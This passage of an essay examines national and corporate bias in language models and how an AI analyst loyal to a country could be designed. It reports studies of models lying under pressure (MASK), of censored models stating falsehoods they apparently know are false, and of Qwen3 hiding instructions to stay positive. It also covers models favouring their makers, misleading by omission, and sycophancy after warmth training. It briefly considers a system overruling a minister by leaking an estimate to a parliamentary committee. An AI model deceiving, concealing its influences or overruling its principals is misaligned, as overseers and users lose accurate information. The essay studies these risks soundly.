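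This is compatible with near-neutral base models. A model may have learned a flattering picture of a government's institutions without favouring that government in an invented dispute over airspace. The picture may also appear in only one language. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models spoke more positively of China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that the language of the question also changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine. An audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, summarised by the think tank CEPA, found that DeepSeek's answers on that war were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but that several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

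A language model that tells one story in Russian and another in Ukrainian may be drawing on two bodies of text that conflict, though a person who did the same would look like a liar.

### What governments have measured

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measures how often models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in December 2025, reports that the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The centre's later *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost.

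The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* (2026) gives examples of distorted answers but doesn't measure how often they occur. Asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, DeepSeek devoted about 80% of its answer to China's official position, which the question had not mentioned. In another answer, it used the words "we believe" when stating that position.

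These evaluators have their own interests. When NIST published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary said the model's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A test that uses only Chinese talking points also can't show whether American models repeat American ones.

The slant sometimes passes to models that other companies build on Chinese ones. *Guided Intelligence*, a qualitative study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, tested models from ten companies, including some of these derivatives, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an exception. A DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it said the evidence showed "internment-type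 facilities".

### Does it help to ask for neutrality?

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 disputed historical events involving Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. For each event they wrote a neutral description and two national viewpoints. Four models had to choose one viewpoint, or say that both were right or both wrong. On disputes between the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time, and the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose it 71% of the time. Qwen chose the American view somewhat more often than the Chinese one. GigaChat-Max also usually chose the American view over the Soviet one.

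A model that prefers one country's account of an event isn't necessarily biased, because that account may be more accurate. Swapping the countries in a scenario avoids this problem by keeping the facts the same, but this can't be done with a real historical event.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 83% of the time, up from 81%, and the other models changed only a little. Bladon and Bent had more success when they told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible. When asked who acted more justifiably, Qwen still clearly favoured China, but the odds of it doing so fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

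Adding a bias was much easier than removing one. When Salnikov's team told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, each chose the Chinese view at least 92% of the time. Anyone can switch off this patriotism by deleting that instruction, whereas a preference that comes from training is harder to switch off. The prompted patriotism is in this way much like the ironic kind Keller recommends.

### Error, lying and hidden reasons

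A model could share some of the traits of Keller's patriot without sharing all of them.

Qwen's bias has something in common with loyalty in the first instance. Bladon and Bent invented eight countries, so no model could have information about them. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least. Its bias therefore follows signs of identity even when a country has no record of good or bad conduct to judge. But the bias may come from beliefs about the real China that carry over to a Chinese-sounding name.

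A model's false statement about a country may just reflect an error in its training text. If that text always wrongly put the deaths in a massacre at forty, the model would repeat the figure, as an honest teacher would repeat one from a bad history book. State media could be the source of such an error, and the model would be no more in bad faith than the teacher.

Other false answers look more like lies. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false, it did nearly as well as an uncensored one. It could hardly have done this if it had learned only the official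 version. The researchers chose questions that tended to produce false answers, so the results don't show how often this happens. The model resembles the minister who has read the army's report and still denies the killings, but we don't know whether it has anything like his intention to deceive.

The reasons a model gives may also leave out what influenced its answer. Suppose a model calls a raid an "invasion" when one country carries it out and a "security operation" when the other does, and cites international law both times. If the prompts differ only in the countries' names, and the pattern holds over many pairs of prompts, the names explain the difference in wording. A reader who saw only one answer would see a legal argument, with no mention of any preference.

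China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) found a case of such favouritism in Qwen3. Asked about China's international reputation, the model replied that the world increasingly views China positively. It did not mention that polls show broadly negative views, though these have recently improved. Before answering, it wrote out reasoning that listed instructions to keep the answer "positive and constructive" and avoid criticism. For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the list said "neutral and objective" instead. The researchers had prompted for such a list, so the model may have partly invented the wording. But they used the same prompt for every country, which makes the contrast harder to dismiss.

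Qwen3's reply to the user concealed these instructions, which is the closest any of these results comes to Keller's patriot. But the patriot's belief depends on her not noticing where it came from, so she could not write "keep it positive" at the top of a page and then sincerely believe what she wrote below. Qwen3 wrote the instruction out and followed it, as a spokesman follows a brief. A model would be closer to bad faith if its favourable answers weakened once it had stated what was influencing them, and if it tended to avoid stating that influence.

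### Testing beliefs apart from statements

Before researchers can call a false answer a lie, they need some way to find out what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to deceive. The paper leaves open whether models believe things as people do.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it neutrally three times, and add indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They also give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release. If the model's statement in that task contradicts its neutral answers, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers are wrong, they count the model as inaccurate. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, like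 the teacher with the bad history book.

None of the 30 models tested was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Developers have since replaced these models, but one finding may still hold for newer ones. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

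Later work has used the benchmark to test ways of making models more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, one of which tests whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already stated. A patriot who has assured her family that the army is innocent faces similar pressure when the next report of wrongdoing arrives.

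The benchmark is less suited to detecting bias that comes from training. Suppose an army fired first in a border clash, and we test three models that write press releases for its defence ministry.

| Answer to a neutral question | Statement in the press release | Verdict under MASK |
|---|---|---|
| The army fired first | The army fired first | Honest and accurate |
| The army fired first | The army did not fire first | Lying |
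| The army did not fire first | The army did not fire first | Honest but inaccurate |

The last model may have read bad sources, or its developer may have trained it to clear the army of blame no matter who asks. MASK would score both cases the same, because it treats the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. Casademunt and colleagues studied models that stated falsehoods even when asked plain questions rather than told to write a press release. They asked the models to check their own answers, which can expose a trained falsehood that comparing neutral and pressured answers would miss.

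MASK is also designed to exclude deception by omission. When the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, the model described good relations between the two countries and mentioned no criticism, an answer that could mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

### Does training preferences change factual answers?

An analyst can give her own country's losses triple weight and still report probabilities honestly. It would be useful to know whether a developer could train a model to do the same, or whether training it to prefer a country would also change its answers to factual questions.

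The censored Qwen models show that post-training can change factual answers, but they don't answer this question, because their developer trained them to avoid certain truths, not just to care more about China. They also seem to have kept much of the knowledge that their answers contradict, so the training changed their statements more than their beliefs. The shifts that Bladon and Bent measured are closer to a change of preference, but their questions were about who was justified, not what had happened.

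There is some evidence of an effect in the opposite direction, with training on facts shifting political preferences. Salnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and others of reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. The study linked training for truthfulness with the emergence of a left-leaning political bias. Training on preferences may well shift factual answers too, though that doesn't follow from this finding.

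A direct test would use two copies of one model, one trained to give a particular country's losses triple weight when recommending a policy and the other trained to weigh every country's losses equally. Researchers would give both copies the same three reports about a border clash and ask how likely it was that the favoured country's army fired first. If the evidence supported a probability of two-thirds, both copies should give that estimate. If the copy trained to favour that country gave 30%, its preference would have spread to its estimate, and asking it to assess its own answer might show whether it still represented the higher figure. The researchers should also ask about clashes between two other countries, because a copy that had only become worse at weighing evidence would get those wrong too.

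## What would each position mean for an AI analyst loyal to one country?

A government that builds an AI system to assess evidence and favour the country's interests has to decide what the system's loyalty should consist of. The border clash shows why that decision matters. Suppose the minister asks the system the same question he asked the human analyst, with the same three reports as evidence. Read honestly, the reports imply a two-thirds chance that the country's own army fired first.

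Keller and his critics wrote about people, so applying their positions to an AI analyst is inference. None of the experiments on language models tested an analyst working for a government.

### Loyalty that needs a good country

If the developers make the system loyal to the country whatever the country is like, and also train it to regard the country as good, it will have the two features that Keller thinks lead to bad faith. If it behaves as Keller's patriot does, it will discount each report a little and tell the minister there is only a 30% chance that the army fired first. It will give the same plausible reasons as the human analyst, without mentioning its loyalty. The minister won't be able to tell from the briefing that the estimate is biased, so he may contest the charge when his country would do better to concede.

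Some AI systems already show a bias like this towards the companies that make them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stories about their own maker more favourably than one would otherwise expect. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. In one of the most slanted answers, a DeepSeek model dismissed an accusation against DeepSeek as "an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor". This is a sensible point, and someone who read only that answer could not tell whether the model would have made it on behalf of another company. Finke and Casper needed a statistical comparison of many answers to detect the bias, so a minister reading one briefing has little chance of noticing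 a similar bias.

They don't know whether the companies intended this. One possible cause they mention is that a company trains its models partly on text by its own employees, who tend to write favorably about the company. A ministry might likewise skew its analyst's output in the army's favor, without meaning to, by training it on the army's own reports.

A rule that the system must say only what it believes would not help, because Keller's patriot says what she believes. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) discuss the worry that such a rule would even reward an AI system for believing whatever is useful to say. They imagine a detective, Cooper, who must pass a lie detector to get secrets out of a flat-earth society, so he takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat. He then speaks sincerely to the members, but only as part of a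 plan to deceive them, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count the whole plan as dishonest. A ministry would be doing the same thing if it trained its analyst to think well of the army so that the analyst could sincerely clear it. If the bias were accidental, there would be no such plan, but the minister would still have the wrong figure.

MacIntyre's account of patriotism suggests a more limited version, in which the developers put only the nation's founding project beyond question and tell the minister so. This analyst could report the honest figure of two-thirds, because the project does not settle who fired first. But if the founders had claimed the whole valley and the minister asked whether the border post stood on his country's soil, the analyst would take the founders' border for granted and treat the neighbour's patrols as intruders.

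With the declaration, the minister would at least know when to ask somebody else. Finke and Casper similarly suggest that developers train models to disclose conflicts of interest. Anthropic's models did so in a small fraction of answers, though they still tended to favour Anthropic. But readers cannot learn from a disclosure how far to correct for the bias. The analyst might also treat more as part of the founding project than its developers intended.

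### Loyal to whom?

Developers could instead train the system to serve the country without any opinion of its merits, much as a patriot might explain her loyalty by saying only that the country is her home. The system's loyalty would then not depend on what it found about the border. Keller's argument gives no reason to expect such a system to bias its estimate, so it should report two-thirds.

But "the country" could mean its people or its government, and Callan's distinction between the two affects who gets to see an AI analyst's estimate. Suppose the minister asks the system to help keep the estimate from a parliamentary committee. A system loyal to the government would help him, but one loyal to the people might refuse, or even send the committee the estimate. A machine would then be overruling an elected government based on its own idea of what the people needed. It seems safer to settle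 in law who may see the estimate than to leave it to the system's understanding of "the country".

Developers also can't assume that a system will be loyal to what they intended. Finke and Casper found no sign that Alibaba's models favour Alibaba, although the earlier Alibaba model that Bladon and Bent tested strongly favoured China.

Callan's own patriot hopes that her people will come to live under just institutions. This hope has no bearing on who fired first, so an analyst built around it could also report the figure honestly. It is more likely to go wrong when the minister asks for a prediction, such as whether the army will punish the commander and tighten its rules without outside supervision. It might attribute each past failure to bad luck and forecast reform too confidently. The minister might then put off the supervision that could prevent another clash.

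Forecasts can be easier to check than judgments of a nation's character, because later events often show whether a forecast was right. The ministry could compare the system's past forecasts of reform at home with what happened, and check whether its forecasts about foreign armies were equally optimistic.

### True briefings that mislead

An analyst with attentional partiality might have the right estimate and still write a misleading briefing. It could fill two pages with the garrison's restraint in earlier incidents and the neighbour's ceasefire violations, then mention the three reports in one line near the end. A busy minister would probably conclude that his army was innocent.

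Nejati-Mehr and colleagues retell an old story about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. They consider his answer dishonest, though less so than a lie, because it told his persecutors less than their question called for. Athanasius had an excellent excuse because his life was in danger, but an analyst briefing its own minister has no such excuse.

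Suze, a character in Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' paper, is closer to Brinkerhoff's patriot. She wants her friend Jeremy to be happy, so she notices only what is good about the music he has composed and sincerely thinks it is great. She knows she has this tendency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that she is not fully honest if she praises the music when Jeremy is deciding whether to show it to a producer, though she may praise it if he only wants to know her taste. By the same reasoning, an analyst that notices mainly what favors its country could draft a speech for a national holiday but should not brief a minister on a border clash. The ministry could reduce the problem by giving the analyst a fixed list of questions to answer about both armies. But if the analyst also chose which documents to search for, its estimate could become as one-sided as its briefing.

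Encroachment could mislead the minister in a different way. Suppose the system put the chance that its own country's soldiers were guilty at two-thirds, but needed 90% confidence before it believed the charge. It would report that the evidence did not yet justify a finding, and the minister might take this to mean that the army was probably innocent. He would learn what he needed only if the report also gave the two-thirds figure.

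Nejati-Mehr and colleagues suggest that a listener's stakes can limit what a speaker may tell them without changing the standard for belief. In one example, Norma has read the weather report and believes that it won't rain. Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, and he asks her about the weather. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think Norma's belief is justified and that she can act on it herself, but that she should not flatly tell Bob it will stay dry, because he would not want to risk his safety on her evidence.

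Under this rule, the analyst shouldn't flatly tell the minister that the army is guilty or that it is innocent, because he could do serious harm by acting on either claim if it were false. The analyst can give him the probability instead.

### Separating the estimate from the advice

On the separation view, the system would report a two-thirds chance that its country's army fired first, then give extra weight to that country's losses when advising the minister. If it stated the weight, he could see how much of the advice came from the evidence and how much from loyalty. If he thought triple weight was too much, he could ask for the advice again at double weight, and no one would have to reread the reports.

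A ministry could separate the two jobs more strictly than one human analyst can. One system would estimate the probability from reports that identified the armies only as A and B. A second, loyal system would know which army was which and recommend a policy. A place name or a type of rifle could still reveal the armies' identities to the first system. The ministry would also have to keep the loyal system from choosing which reports the first one read.

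An analyst that followed the acceptance view in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* would still put the chance that its army was guilty at two-thirds, but would reason and plan as though the army were innocent. This could be useful if the minister wanted a negotiating position, as long as the analyst labeled the army's innocence a working assumption in its report.

Such a label has to reach every reader. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give the example of Moritz, who goes climbing with Kin and Bella. Bella is always fifteen minutes late, so Moritz tells them both to meet at 16:15. Kin knows from an earlier conversation that he means 16:30, so Moritz is honest with Kin but dishonest with Bella. Similarly, a minister who had asked for a working assumption would not be misled by the sentence "our army did not fire first". A parliamentary committee might be misled if it received the same report after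 another AI system had shortened it and cut the line that explained the assumption.

| Position | What the analyst reports | What its government learns | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A 30% chance that its army fired first | A wrong figure with plausible reasons | Nothing in the briefing reveals the bias |
| Non-evaluative attachment | A two-thirds chance | The honest figure | The system serves the government against the people, or overrules it in their name |
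| Hope | A two-thirds chance, with a confident forecast of reform | The truth about the clash but not about the army's prospects | The minister puts off outside supervision |
| Attentional partiality | True facts, most of them favourable | Less than it needs to know | The minister infers that the army is innocent |
| Separation | A two-thirds chance, with advice that favours the country | The figure, and the weight behind the advice | Loyalty affects the choice of evidence, or the estimate itself |
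| Acceptance | Plans that assume the army is innocent | What to do on that assumption | Somebody removes the label |
| Encroachment | No finding yet | Little, unless the report states the credence | The minister mistakes caution for an acquittal |
| Exempt founding project | A two-thirds chance, but the founders' border as fact | Where not to rely on the system | The blind spot is larger than the one declared |

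### How an AI analyst differs from a patriot

Developers don't have to build an AI analyst that needs its country to be good, as Keller's patriot does. The shifts that Bladon and Bent measured in post-training suggest that a model's national preferences depend at least partly on what developers do, whether or not they intend the result. Whether an analyst's loyalty involves endorsement, as Keller's third premise holds, would then be a design choice, and his argument would be a reason to leave the endorsement out.

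An AI analyst may also not need a high opinion of its country to keep working for it. In Brinkerhoff's account, citizens serve their country more willingly if they think well of it, but a system that reads every report with equal care, whatever it has found so far, gains nothing from a flattering opinion.

Still, a model's beliefs about itself can affect whether it tries. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. For some models the reactions expressed a belief that one is incapable, and for others the opposite belief. On factual questions that the models could answer, the first group replied "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the second. These beliefs were about the self, not about a country, but the result makes it unsafe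 to assume that an analyst's opinions would never affect its effort.

Keller's patriot deceives herself because she has something to lose, but it is unclear whether a language model does. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies in which political cues had changed how people judged policies and arguments. They tested ten models without giving them any personality, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. However, several models often declined to answer, and earlier studies that gave models a political affiliation or an occupation found biases like those of people. A loyal analyst would have been given a side, so the earlier studies may be a better guide to how it would behave.

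The concept of honesty may not apply to an AI analyst. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues tie honesty to trust, which they distinguish from reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. If the analyst is a tool, it can be neither honest nor in bad faith, and the minister should ask only how reliable it is. He could check, for example, whether about two-thirds of the claims it rates as two-thirds likely turn out to be true.

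The most important difference between human and AI analysts is probably that an AI can be copied. Finke and Casper point out that people's biases vary from person to person, while every copy of an AI system has the same ones. In a ministry with ten human analysts, one may have a brother in the garrison and another may distrust generals, and they will argue. Ten copies of one system are likely to discount the same reports for the same reasons, and a minister who takes their agreement for ten independent opinions will be more confident than he should be. If the neighbouring government also relies on a system biased in favour of its own army, each side may conclude that the other fired first and is lying when it denies it.

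Copying also makes the bias easier to correct. A developer who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them and can replace them together, whereas nobody can retrain a whole generation of human patriots.

### Can developers train loyalty without changing beliefs?

Developers can choose how to ground a system's loyalty only if they can train that loyalty without also changing what the system treats as true. Some evidence suggests that this is difficult. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on more than 3,600 chatbot answers that an AI system had rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The warmer models' error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a mistaken belief. Training three of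 the models on colder rewrites did no comparable harm, so the warmth probably caused the additional errors. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default".

Loyalty differs from warmth, but a developer might teach it in a similar way, by rewriting accurate answers to sound devoted to the country. If the effect is also similar, the system's estimates will become less accurate even though every training example was true. The errors might also favour the minister rather than the country. For example, if he said he was sure the neighbouring country had fired first, the system might agree.

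The experiments by Wu and colleagues raise a problem for non-evaluative loyalty in particular. The researchers trained ten models on replies that reflected a belief, though words naming it appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. All ten came to favour that belief on kinds of questions they had not been trained on, including what they would notice, what they would remember and how they would explain events. Suppose developers wanted a system that cared about a country without judging it, and trained it on the reactions of people who love the country. If most of those people also think the country is good, the system could pick up that opinion even if no reply stated it. Training can also instil a neighbouring belief more strongly than the intended one. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels unlovable shifted more towards believing one is worthless than towards believing one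 is unlovable.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested two common ways of limiting how much training changes a model. These methods generally kept a trait from spreading to other subjects only to the extent that the model also learned the trait less well. A developer who used them to keep loyalty out of the analyst's estimates would probably also get less loyal advice.

Other experiments suggest that separation is possible if the training is light. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light. They used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether it represented such claims as true. A model trained on 300 answers in character played its part convincingly, but the probe's scores for the false claims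 moved only 5% of the way from its typical score for falsehoods to its typical score for truths. When challenged, the model defended the claims 14% of the time. This is quite like acceptance, since the model spoke as if the claims were true but what it represented as true changed little.

A deeper method, which also trained the model on descriptions it had written of itself in character, moved the claims by 0.12. The model then defended them 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the results suggest that the more thoroughly developers build loyalty into a system's character, the less they can rely on its estimates staying the same.

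It may also matter which persona developers train to be loyal. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that behaviour trained in one persona spread more widely when researchers had first made that persona more like the model's default character. A ministry might therefore train loyalty only into an adviser persona very unlike the default character, and get its probability estimates from the default character.

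None of these experiments trained a model to favour a country and then asked it who had fired first, so we don't know whether that precaution would be enough. A ministry that can't test the precaution could leave loyalty out of the system. Once the minister has an unbiased figure, he can give his own country's losses triple weight himself.
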